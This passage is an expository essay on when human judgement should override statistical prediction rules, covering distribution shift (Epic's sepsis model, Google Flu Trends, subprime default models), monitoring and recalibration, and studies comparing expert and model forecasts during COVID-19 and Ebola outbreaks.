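Ignoring her own view altogether ($w = 0$) gives an error of 160. The best constant weight is about 0.42, which lowers it to 94. But if she used her own forecast for the one product in ten where she knew something and the algorithm's for the other nine, it would be only 22.5. Averaging is better than always following the algorithm, but it loses most of what a more selective person would gain. (These numbers are invented too. If private information never mattered, any averaging at all would do harm.)

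In the first experiment, people online predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's forecasts. They did tend to give those forecasts a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

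With this remedy, the planner starts from the algorithm's forecast of 100 units instead of making her own, and adjusts it only for what she knows that the algorithm doesn't include. If she has nothing to add, she leaves the forecast alone. To do this, she has to know what the algorithm already includes. The bail judges who were stricter with people on parole, when the risk score already included parole, might have avoided that mistake if they had seen a list of the score's inputs. Professionals may not respond as the online participants did, since they have habits to break and may dislike being told to ignore their general impression of a case.

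### What the successful exceptions have in common

Like Meehl's broken leg, the more convincing exceptions here mostly rest on objective facts and need no doubtful theory. A colleague could verify a prescription for blood thinners, an empty warehouse, a history of earlier reports or a missed appointment.

Of these facts, only the empty warehouse comes close to Meehl's standard of a nearly perfect link with the outcome. Many patients on blood thinners recover without treatment, and many students who miss an appointment pass their exams. The effects also depend on other facts, such as how much the patient is bleeding.

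These weaker facts can still justify an override because the rule's forecast is often much less certain than the one about Professor X. A fact has to be almost decisive to reverse a 90 per cent forecast. But if the rule gives a patient a 55 per cent chance of recovering at home, a fact that lowers it by ten points is enough to justify admission, even when both mistakes are equally bad. A smaller drop is enough when missing a sick patient is worse than admitting a healthy one. Anyone should accept an exception with Meehl's four features against a strong forecast. Requiring all four is too strict when the forecast is close to the cut-off, although a fact that people can check is still a much better reason to override than an impression.

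The people in these studies had also learned from long experience what their private information meant. Emergency doctors have seen many patients on blood thinners. The hotline workers had learned to judge a family's records before the county introduced a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired afterwards would be as good at noticing when the score was wrong.

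## How rules fail when the world changes

A fire at the cinema makes the formula's forecast wrong for everyone who was planning to go, whereas a broken leg or an arrest affects only the forecast for Professor X. After a fire, knowing more about Professor X or listing more exceptions wouldn't help the sociologist, who would have to use a different formula or do without one until the cinema reopens.

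The fire is an extreme case of distribution shift, which occurs when the population of cases, or the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, changes after someone has built the rule. Such a shift calls for a new rule because it makes the old one wrong for many cases at once. An exception is enough for a broken leg, since the rule still fits the other cases.

People can mistake a shift for a run of exceptions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did this with a database fault. They corrected only the wrong scores they noticed, so other families' scores stayed wrong. A shift can also do more damage than a rare exception. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg, a formula that ignores broken legs loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, but a shift can make the formula wrong in any share of cases.

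### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a population of cases by its joint distribution, $P(X, Y)$, which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs $X$ and outcome $Y$. A shift, as *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it, is a difference in this joint distribution between the data that trained a model and the data it meets later. The joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

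$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | The sociologist takes the formula to a town with more pensioners, who go to the cinema as often as pensioners elsewhere |
| Changed base rate | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Flu spreads, but people who have it show the usual symptoms |
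| Changed relation | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Possibly $P(X)$ | Everyone buys a television, and keen filmgoers start staying at home |

Changed inputs do the least harm. A formula that is right about pensioners stays right however many pensioners there are. But if the original 750 people included only three pensioners, its predictions about them were mostly guesses, and those guesses matter more in the new town, which has more pensioners.

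A changed base rate also alters $P(Y \mid X)$, since a cough is more likely to mean flu when more people have flu. Unlike other changes in the relation, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so a single correction repairs the rule. Television, by contrast, might keep film fans at home but make no difference to couples on dates, and no single correction would work for both groups.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different causes of shift occur together more often than not.

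### The same test at a different base rate

Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't. A hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 per cent are ill. The test detects 180 of the 200 ill patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so about 69 per cent of its positive results are right. Then the hospital starts testing everybody who walks in, and only 2 per cent of them are ill. Among every 1,000 people, the test now detects 18 of the 20 who are ill and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Only about 16 per cent of its positive results are right, although the test hasn't changed.

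The test is right for 90 per cent of patients in both settings, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy wouldn't notice the change. But calling every patient healthy would be right 98 per cent of the time after the change, up from 80 per cent before it. By Meehl and Rosen's standard, the test was therefore worth using only before the change.

Anyone who knows the new base rate can easily make the correction. A positive result is nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so it multiplies the odds of illness by nine. At a base rate of 20 per cent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and at 2 per cent they rise from 1:49 to 9:49. The factor of nine still applies if the rates of positive results among ill and healthy patients stay the same. Those rates may change, because people who walk in off the street often have milder disease, which is harder to detect.

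### A sepsis model in new hospitals and a pandemic

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American hospital software company, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic health record and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital, they found a value of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and an alert meant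 only a 12 per cent chance of sepsis.

The researchers changed the outcome as well as testing the model at a new hospital, so the move can't explain the whole gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment clinicians acted, so the model was credited with predicting cases that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. For a hospital that wants early warning, this amounts to a changed relation, because the outcome it cares about differs from the one the model learned, but it doesn't show that Michigan's patients were unusual.

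*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of the same model, and 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The model gave no alert in 3,180 of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis, and half of its sepsis alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and many were poor. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that these patients differed from those Epic used to build the model, but the definition of sepsis also differed.

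The COVID-19 pandemic is a cleaner case, because the hospitals, the model and the cut-off stayed the same while the patients changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled routine operations. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set one off rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

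Cancelled operations explain only part of this. If the cancellations had removed only patients who never set off alerts, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts a day, equal to 14 per cent of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual.

The inputs had clearly changed, and the base rate of sepsis may have risen too. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether the relation between the inputs and sepsis changed. They point out that even a correct alert might have misled staff, because many hospitals respond to sepsis alerts as if the infection were bacterial, and COVID-19 is viral. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. This was a sensible response to a shift because it applied to every patient instead of leaving each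 nurse to decide which alerts to ignore.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the old version in all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its cut-off at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that used another system's cut-off could have missed far more cases than it intended, or given its nurses too many alerts to handle.

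The base rate of sepsis in the four systems ran from 2.2 to 7.1 per cent. At those alert cut-offs, 20 per cent of alerts were right in the system with the least sepsis, against 13 per cent at Michigan, which had more than twice as much. Anyone who corrected only for the base rate, as in the arithmetic of the invented test, would have expected the opposite. The model cleared healthy patients more reliably in the system with less sepsis, probably because more of its cases began before the patient arrived, and those are easier to spot.

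### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), usually arrive about two weeks late, and Google hoped to produce its estimates sooner.

Google's engineers built Flu Trends by looking through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 past data points on flu. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by accident. The engineers removed terms that merely followed the seasons, such as searches about high-school basketball, but the model still partly detected winter rather than flu. In 2009 swine flu spread outside the usual season, and the model missed it.

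The engineers revised the model that year. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and during the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. A likely cause is that Google had changed its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting further searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". One search about a cough could then lead to several about flu, so the same number of flu searches meant less flu. Alarming news stories may also have prompted healthy people to search for flu, but a scare in one winter can't explain two years of errors. Google had probably caused much of the change in how searches related to flu while trying to improve a different product.

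A simple forecast from the CDC's delayed figures was off by an average of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two and continually recalibrating reduced the average error to 0.23. The searches did contain useful information, but the fixed rule for interpreting them was out of date.

### Mortgages that looked the same

Lenders once kept most of the mortgages they made, and lost money if the borrowers stopped paying. With securitisation, a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors, who then bear the loss. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this changed what a credit score meant. (The paper appeared in its final form in 2015. The figures here are from the earlier version.)

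A lender who keeps a loan has good reason to ask how secure the borrower's job is, or whether someone has inflated the value of the house. Investors who buy loans can't verify the answers, so they pay according to recorded facts such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A lender who plans to sell the loan therefore gains little by asking.

Imagine 100 applicants with the same credit score. Eighty are sound, with a 5 per cent chance of default, and twenty are shaky, with a 50 per cent chance. A careful lender who interviews them all and turns away fifteen of the shaky ones will see just under 8 per cent of its loans default. If it stops interviewing and lends to all 100, the figure is 14 per cent. A model that goes by the credit score can't tell these two groups of borrowers apart. (These numbers are invented.)

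Rajan and his colleagues fitted a model to subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised relatively few of them. They then used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew. It predicted that about 6 per cent of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9 per cent did.

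Three findings support their explanation. The share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan sizes rose over the period from 3 per cent to almost half, as expected if lenders had stopped using other information. From 2003, the errors were larger for loans with little paperwork, where the lender's own enquiries matter most. When the researchers repeated the exercise entirely within the early period, using loans with little paperwork issued in 1999 and 2000, the average error was about zero.

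Falling house prices also contributed to the defaults, but they can't explain the errors for loans issued up to 2004, because national prices were still higher two years later. About half of the error remained even when Rajan and colleagues gave the model actual future house prices, which no forecaster could have known. Securitisation is unlikely to be the full explanation either, because default models have also failed in a period when private firms securitised hardly any mortgages.

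The economist Robert Lucas had described the general problem in 1976. A relationship measured under one set of incentives may not hold when those incentives change, because people change their behaviour. Here the rule was part of the cause, because investors' trust in the recorded facts gave lenders a reason to choose borrowers who looked good on those facts and to neglect everything else.

### Why the failure can go unnoticed

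A rule's answer doesn't show that the conditions behind the rule have changed. The cinema formula would still give Professor X a probability of .90 after everyone had bought a television. Machine learning doesn't solve this problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising a change of context and may keep making wrong predictions with confidence.

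The errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a rule decides 1,000 cases a year and is wrong about 20 per cent of them. If its mistakes are independent, it will make between 175 and 225 in nearly every year. But if it is wrong 15 per cent of the time in nine years out of ten and 65 per cent of the time in the tenth, the long-run average is still 20 per cent, and the bad year brings 650 mistakes. Anyone who tested the rule only in the good years would overestimate its accuracy. And if every bank or hospital uses the same rule, they all have their bad year at once, so none can discover the problem by comparing itself with one that is doing better.

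Sometimes the rule affects its own score. Wong and colleagues note that a sepsis alert may prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used, so an alert could make itself look correct. (They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which is reassuring.)

### Monitoring and recalibration

Defenders of rules have a good reply, which is that rules need maintenance. Users should test a rule before moving it to a new setting, keep checking its forecasts against outcomes, and update it when they become less accurate. Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave much the same advice in 1989. An update can be as simple as shifting every forecast up or down, or as thorough as rebuilding the model, and *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* mentions statistical procedures for choosing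 between them. The defenders can add that none of the three failures shows an expert doing better than the rule. An updated rule did better in the flu case, but whether people cope with change better than rules do is a separate question.

Monitoring can start before the outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared its outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, which doesn't require knowing who died. The comparison detected the first wave of COVID-19 in April 2020 and a fall in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It showed no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third test.

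Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the hospitals' model whenever the comparison raised a warning. During the pandemic, the updated model's area under the curve was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. An improvement is plausible, but not one this large. The measure can't go above 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is barely better than chance.

However, monitoring only inputs and forecasts can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. A bank could have checked its applicants' credit scores every day and seen no change while borrowers with those scores became more likely to default. Detecting such a shift requires data on outcomes, which can take a long time to arrive.

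The mortgage study shows the effect of the delay. When Rajan and his colleagues refitted their model each year on all earlier loans, its error for loans issued in 2006 fell from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1, a reduction of about 40 per cent. This overstates what yearly updating could have achieved at the time. The researchers counted defaults over two years, so a forecaster at the start of 2006 would have had complete results only for loans issued up to the end of 2003, but the researchers could also use those from 2004 and 2005. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent, but not until November 2007, when the market for subprime securities was already collapsing.

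It takes longer to notice that a rule has started to fail when the rule is used less often. If a rule's error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, it takes roughly 70 to 80 outcomes to have a good chance of telling the change apart from bad luck. A hospital sees that many in days, but an organisation that makes ten such decisions a year would need seven or eight years, and the world may well have changed again by then.

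Recalibration also depends on mistakes that have already happened. That is tolerable when each mistake is a needless alert or an ordinary bad loan, but not when a single mistake would be a catastrophe, as some people fear releasing the wrong AI model would be. In such cases, people using a rule have to act as soon as they suspect a shift, either by suspending the rule, as Michigan did, or by moving the cut-off for every case towards the safer mistake. Both options have drawbacks. Michigan's patients went without sepsis alerts during a pandemic, and nobody has shown whether they were better or worse off.

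The suspicion that the world has changed can be as mistaken as a clinician's belief that one patient is an exception, but it is easier to test if outcomes come quickly. It implies that the rule is now wrong about many cases, and anyone can check that against the last hundred outcomes. Without those outcomes, someone has to judge whether the change matters, and that one judgment applies to every case the rule decides.

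## Whether people judge better than rules in novel situations

If the cinema burns down and the sociologist asks its manager what filmgoers will do instead of using the formula, the manager's answer will also be a guess. The manager has watched the customers for twenty years and knows who comes on a wet Friday and who brings children, but none of that experience covers what they do when there is no cinema.

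A novel situation is one unlike those from which both the rule and the expert learned. Sometimes a situation is new only to the rule. For example, a hospital's model may have no data on a tropical disease that one of the doctors treated for years abroad. The hospital should listen to that doctor because she has private information, an advantage nobody has in a novel situation.

The argument for overriding a rule because of novelty usually runs like this:

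1. A rule is reliable only in situations like those it learned from.
2. This situation is unlike them.
3. So the rule is unreliable here.
4. Where the rule is unreliable, an expert judges better.
5. So an expert should override the rule here.

People who make this argument seldom state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Showing that the rule has become worse only compares it with how well it used to do, not with people's judgment. The first premise is also a little too strong, since a formula that is right about pensioners stays right in a town where most people are pensioners.

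A rule that becomes less accurate in a new situation may still be more accurate than an expert, because the expert's accuracy may fall too. Suppose a rule is normally right 80 per cent of the time and an expert 70 per cent. If the rule's accuracy drops to 60 per cent in a new situation, the expert is the better choice only if her accuracy has dropped by fewer than ten points. If it has dropped to 55 per cent, the rule is still better.

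She might well lose less, because she can read the news, think about causes and change her mind quickly, which a fixed formula can't do. But a novel situation gives her few outcomes to learn from and many vivid events that could sway her, like the violent arrests that unsettled some of the bail judges.

### Predicting from theory

The strongest argument for human judgment is that people can sometimes predict an outcome from its causes, without any past cases to count. Meehl's example was the first atomic bomb, exploded in July 1945. Physicists expected it to work even though nobody had exploded one before, and it did. They were so sure of another design, the one used on Hiroshima, that they never tested it in full beforehand.

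Dawes, Faust and Meehl set three conditions for a forecast of this kind. The forecaster has to know the causes that matter, measure them accurately, and have a well-corroborated theory for predicting the outcome from those measurements.

Even for the bomb, these conditions held better for some questions than for others. Scientists at the 1945 test bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons. In 1954, American designers expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 million tons, but it yielded 15 million. The underlying physics was very well tested, but the designers had left out a cause of the yield by assuming that one form of the lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

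Few fields predict novel situations as well as physics. Space engineers landed a probe on Saturn's moon Titan at the first attempt, using laws of motion tested for three centuries. Pharmacologists can predict that a drug the kidneys clear will build up in a patient with kidney failure, even if the trials excluded such patients. Such a prediction could be a good reason for a doctor to depart from a guideline. A clinician who bases a forecast on a mother-figure meets none of the three conditions.

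The physicists are a slightly odd example of judgement beating rules, though, because they calculated their forecast. A calculation from theory is itself a rule, and anyone who can do the mathematics can check it. Their success mostly supports replacing a rule based on past cases with one based on theory. Still, they had no formula for choosing which theory to use or which causes to include. They had to judge that themselves, and Castle Bravo shows that they could get it wrong.

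### Political experts

Experts on politics have many theories, but none comes close to meeting those conditions. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 of these experts on questions such as whether a government would fall, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 15 per cent of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not. On average, the experts were less accurate than simple rules that assumed the latest trend would continue. They were also hardly more accurate in their own specialities than well-read people from other fields.

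A rule that always predicts more of the same misses every revolution. It could still beat Tetlock's experts on average, probably because they predicted many upheavals that never came and lost more accuracy on those than they gained on the few they got right. Tetlock's averages combine quiet years with upheavals, so they can't show who did better in the upheavals alone. But an expert who wants to override the rule only at turning points has to identify them beforehand, and these experts evidently weren't good at that.

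### The first months of COVID-19

Epidemiology falls somewhere between physics and politics. Its theory of how infections multiply is well established, but its forecasts depend on how many people meet, which changes with fear, weather and government orders.

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, disease modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone predicted four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true value.

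| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

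(Only the number of deaths is a direct count. The other outcomes are estimates that rely on a fatality rate from researchers at Imperial College.)

Expertise helped, although the disease was new to everyone. The experts were closer than the public on all four questions, and they kept an advantage when Recchia and colleagues compared them with only the most numerate quarter of the public. They did best on the UK fatality rate, which depends more on biology than on what people and governments do, but the typical expert was still out by a factor of two. On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the outcome, compared with the three or so that would have if their confidence had been justified.

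Other early forecasts were also too low. A survey in Germany in mid-March asked how many people there would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the actual toll passed the median answer 16 days later. In a British survey from the same month, health workers predicted better than other people but still inaccurately, according to *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Experts can also predict too many deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which four of seven "best case" scenarios had more deaths than occurred.

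These surveys compare experts with the public, so they don't test whether experts do better than a rule. In some cases there was hardly any rule to compare the experts with. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of disease modellers between February and May 2020, when few public predictions from computer models were available. An organisation with no rule for a situation has to ask someone, and the surveys suggest it should ask people who know the subject.

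### People and models facing the same outbreak

Several researchers have since given people and computer models the same outbreak to forecast. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) did this with a familiar disease and an unfamiliar one in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. For two American flu seasons, volunteers looked at charts of past seasons and drew how they thought the current one would continue. Their combined forecasts were often more accurate than those of several statistical systems. The unfamiliar disease was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne infection then spreading through parts of the Americas where it had been almost unknown. The chikungunya forecasters were all experts, and they did slightly worse than the computer models.

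People had their advantage where they had seen many earlier examples, which is the reverse of what the argument from novelty predicts. However, this evidence covers only one new disease, and the forecasters and the task changed along with the disease.

COVID-19 allowed longer comparisons. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts during the winter of 2020–21 for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022). The forecasters mostly worked on infectious diseases or had some interest in forecasting. The same group repeated the exercise in Britain as the Delta variant spread and reported the results in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024). Both times they compared the people's combined forecast with a combination of other teams' models. The score penalises a forecast for missing the outcome and for giving a wide range.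 In the table, a figure below 1 means the people did better.

| Forecasts two weeks ahead | Counting the size of errors | Counting errors in proportion to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, cases | 0.89 | – |
| Germany and Poland, deaths | 1.26 | – |
| UK, cases | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| UK, deaths | 1.06 | 0.97 |

In Germany and Poland people were better at forecasting cases and worse at deaths. Deaths follow from cases after a fairly regular delay, and a model can calculate that better than a person can. Cases depend more on things like a new lockdown. In Britain the winner depends on how one counts errors. (The British comparison isn't entirely clean, because the combination of models included the people's forecast as one of its nine or ten members. People in both studies could also look at models before they answered.)

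Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) are more positive, writing in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* that combined human forecasts often outperformed computational models. The German and Polish study, however, had a median of only six people per forecast, and the only two who took part every week were researchers running the study.

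Turning points are more informative about novelty than averages over a whole season, because most weeks resemble the week before. Neither the people nor the models predicted that German cases would stop rising in November 2020, and both overshot the British peak in July 2021. But once German cases had begun to fall, people adjusted fastest and the combined models slowest, perhaps because people knew about the partial lockdown and the new limits on testing.

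The people were also badly overconfident. Their ranges should have contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time, but did so only 55 per cent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 per cent four weeks ahead. The website had offered them a wider range as a starting point, which they narrowed.

In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) tested people who were closer to the events. Between November 2019 and March 2020, they interviewed 15 experts on the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of them from the World Health Organization. The experts estimated the probability that each of several districts would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases the following month. Two fairly simple models estimated the same probabilities from recent cases, population and the distance between districts.

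As a group, the experts were about as accurate as the models overall. The experts expected too many small flare-ups and too few large ones. On average they gave the district of Mandima a 72 per cent chance of two or more cases in December, and it had none. They gave Beni no chance of 20 or more in January, and it had 22. Some experts were interviewed two weeks before the month began, so the models had more recent data, and the comparison may slightly understate the experts' accuracy.

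One result seems to favour experts in unfamiliar places, but it is weak evidence. For districts outside the main survey, experts could name any they thought were at risk, and as a group they beat the models in every month. But only two of those districts, Butembo and Katwa, reached two cases, both in December, and only two of the ten experts had named them. The scoring treated every district an expert didn't name as a forecast of zero, so an expert who named none would have had a perfect score in January, February and March. Both districts had also been among the worst hit earlier in the outbreak, so they were hardly unfamiliar.

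*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that a good record in familiar cases is a poor guide to whom to trust in new ones. Researchers learned how much weight to give people's forecasts and an AI model's on several topics, then used those weights on a topic they had left out. On some topics this did no harm. For questions about closing prices, the borrowed weights did better than weights learned on the topic itself, perhaps because they were based on more data. On other topics they did worse, and the pattern was hard to predict.

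*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the mistakes that people and models make as material becomes harder to perceive. Many models whose mistakes closely resembled people's on mildly unusual material no longer ranked highly for similarity on very unusual material. This doesn't show whether people or models were more accurate. But it does mean that a person might catch model errors that she would have shared in easier cases, provided that somebody can tell which of the two to believe.

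None of this supports the view that experts generally do better, or worse, than a rule where the rule becomes unreliable. In outbreaks, groups of people have done about as well as models, and better when they knew of an event the models left out. That advantage comes from having information the models lack, and novelty only makes it more likely that such information exists.

### A simpler rule

An organisation that distrusts its rule can also switch to a simpler one. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a forecast that the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness would be the same as in the latest official figure. Between 2007 and 2015, this forecast had roughly half the average error of Google Flu Trends, which drew on millions of searches.

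The single figure works because it contains very little history to unlearn. Suppose the weekly level of flu varies around a steady average with a standard deviation of 1. One rule forecasts next week from last week alone, and another from the average of the last ten weeks. With $n$ weeks of data, the expected squared error in a stable world is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n},$$

which is 2 for the one-week rule and 1.1 for the ten-week rule. While nothing changes, the longer memory is clearly better, because it averages out the noise.

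If the level suddenly jumps by 3, both rules fail to predict it. A week later the one-week rule has caught up, but nine of the ten weeks in the other rule's average are still from before the jump. Over the ten weeks from the jump, the squared errors total about 29 for the one-week rule and 46 for the ten-week rule. The one-week rule is therefore better overall if jumps of this size come more often than about once in 28 weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show the tradeoff: the one-week rule gives worse forecasts in ordinary weeks and smaller errors after a change.

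Other simple rules benefit from having few numbers that could be wrong. Burgess's parole count, for instance, had no weights to fit. Carefully fitted weights should predict better while conditions stay the same, but they may also reflect peculiarities of the time and place the data came from.

Simple rules aren't always safer, because a rule that relies on one fact is useless when that fact stops mattering. The flu forecast also needs new outcomes every week and a short horizon. In the second week of April 2020, about 900 people a day were dying of COVID-19 in Britain. Someone who assumed this rate would continue until December would have predicted nearly 250,000 deaths, more than three times the real number. The experts understood that the lockdown would have some effect, and their median prediction was too low by a factor of 2.5.

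### Rules that decline to answer

Designers could also build a rule to give no answer when a case is unfamiliar. They might measure how far each new case lies from the nearest cases in the rule's data and have the rule abstain beyond a certain distance. Or they might have it abstain whenever its most likely answer has too low a probability.

Someone then has to decide what happens to the cases the rule can't decide. Giving them to a person again assumes, without support, that a person will judge them better. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, leaving control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. They pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Earlier that year another crew lost both engines just after leaving New York. Their checklist was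 written for much higher altitudes, but they landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. These two cases can't show which outcome is more typical.

The alternative is a cautious default, such as keeping a patient in hospital overnight or postponing a launch, which doesn't require anyone to be good at judging strange cases. But it only works when there is a safe option, which a pilot in mid-air doesn't have, and every false alarm causes a needless delay, as it does with a one-way override.

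The larger problem is that unfamiliarity is hard to detect. A case can differ from past cases in ways that don't matter. A professor with green hair may be unlike all 750 people in the sociologist's sample and still go to the cinema just as often. A formula can also miss differences that do matter, because it can detect novelty only in the facts it receives. Professor X's broken leg doesn't make the case look unusual, because the data don't record leg injuries.

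A rule's confidence is also an unreliable sign that something is wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting how accurate an image classifier will be on shifted data before anyone has checked its answers. Four methods did relatively well overall, including one that used the classifier's own confidence, but all four failed on many datasets. The hardest datasets were those where the mix of subgroups had changed. On these, at most one method had a rank correlation above 0.7 between predicted and actual accuracy (1 would be a perfect ordering), and many had a negative correlation, meaning they tended to rank worse classifiers above better ones.

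Overconfidence about particular groups may be the reason. In one collection of celebrity photographs, nearly all the blond people were women, and classifiers trained on it tended to label blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. A rule that abstained only when it was unsure would have answered in those cases and been wrong.

### Noticing and deciding

People have an advantage in noticing such things because they aren't limited to the recorded facts. Anyone who walks past the burnt-out cinema knows that the formula no longer applies, but they may not be able to predict where the customers will go instead.

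During the pandemic, people could notice that conditions had changed without being able to predict accurately. According to *Chimeric forecasting*, American disease modellers surveyed early on warned how severe the virus would be, though they were very uncertain about the number of confirmed cases and deaths. The forecasters in Germany and Poland recognised a change in the trend before the models' predictions reflected it, but then gave ranges that were far too narrow. The nurses at Michigan could tell that something was wrong with the sepsis alerts without knowing how to predict sepsis in patients with the new virus.

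A claim that a situation is new is also easier to check than a prediction, which usually can't be checked until the outcome is known. A colleague can ask which assumption behind the rule has failed, then look at whether it has. That is easy to do if the claim is that the cinema has burnt down, but harder if it is that the public mood has changed.

So an organisation could let people suspend a rule when they think a situation is new, without also letting them decide the case themselves. A fallback chosen in advance, such as a simpler rule or a cautious default, would apply until someone had found out more. Nobody seems to have measured how often people are right when they say that a situation is new, and Tetlock's findings on experts suggest that false alarms would be common. The organisation therefore needs a fallback whose results it can tolerate when the alarm is false.

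Sometimes no fallback exists and someone has to decide. The outbreak studies support combining several people's forecasts rather than picking the best expert, since no single expert in the Ebola study did better overall than the group. Forecasts from people and models can also be combined. In Germany and Poland, researchers added their own forecasts, from people and from one model, to those of the other teams. This lowered the error for cases two weeks ahead by about 10 per cent but made almost no difference for deaths. Forecasters should also give a much wider range than feels natural.

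## Whether fast capability change makes AI release an exception

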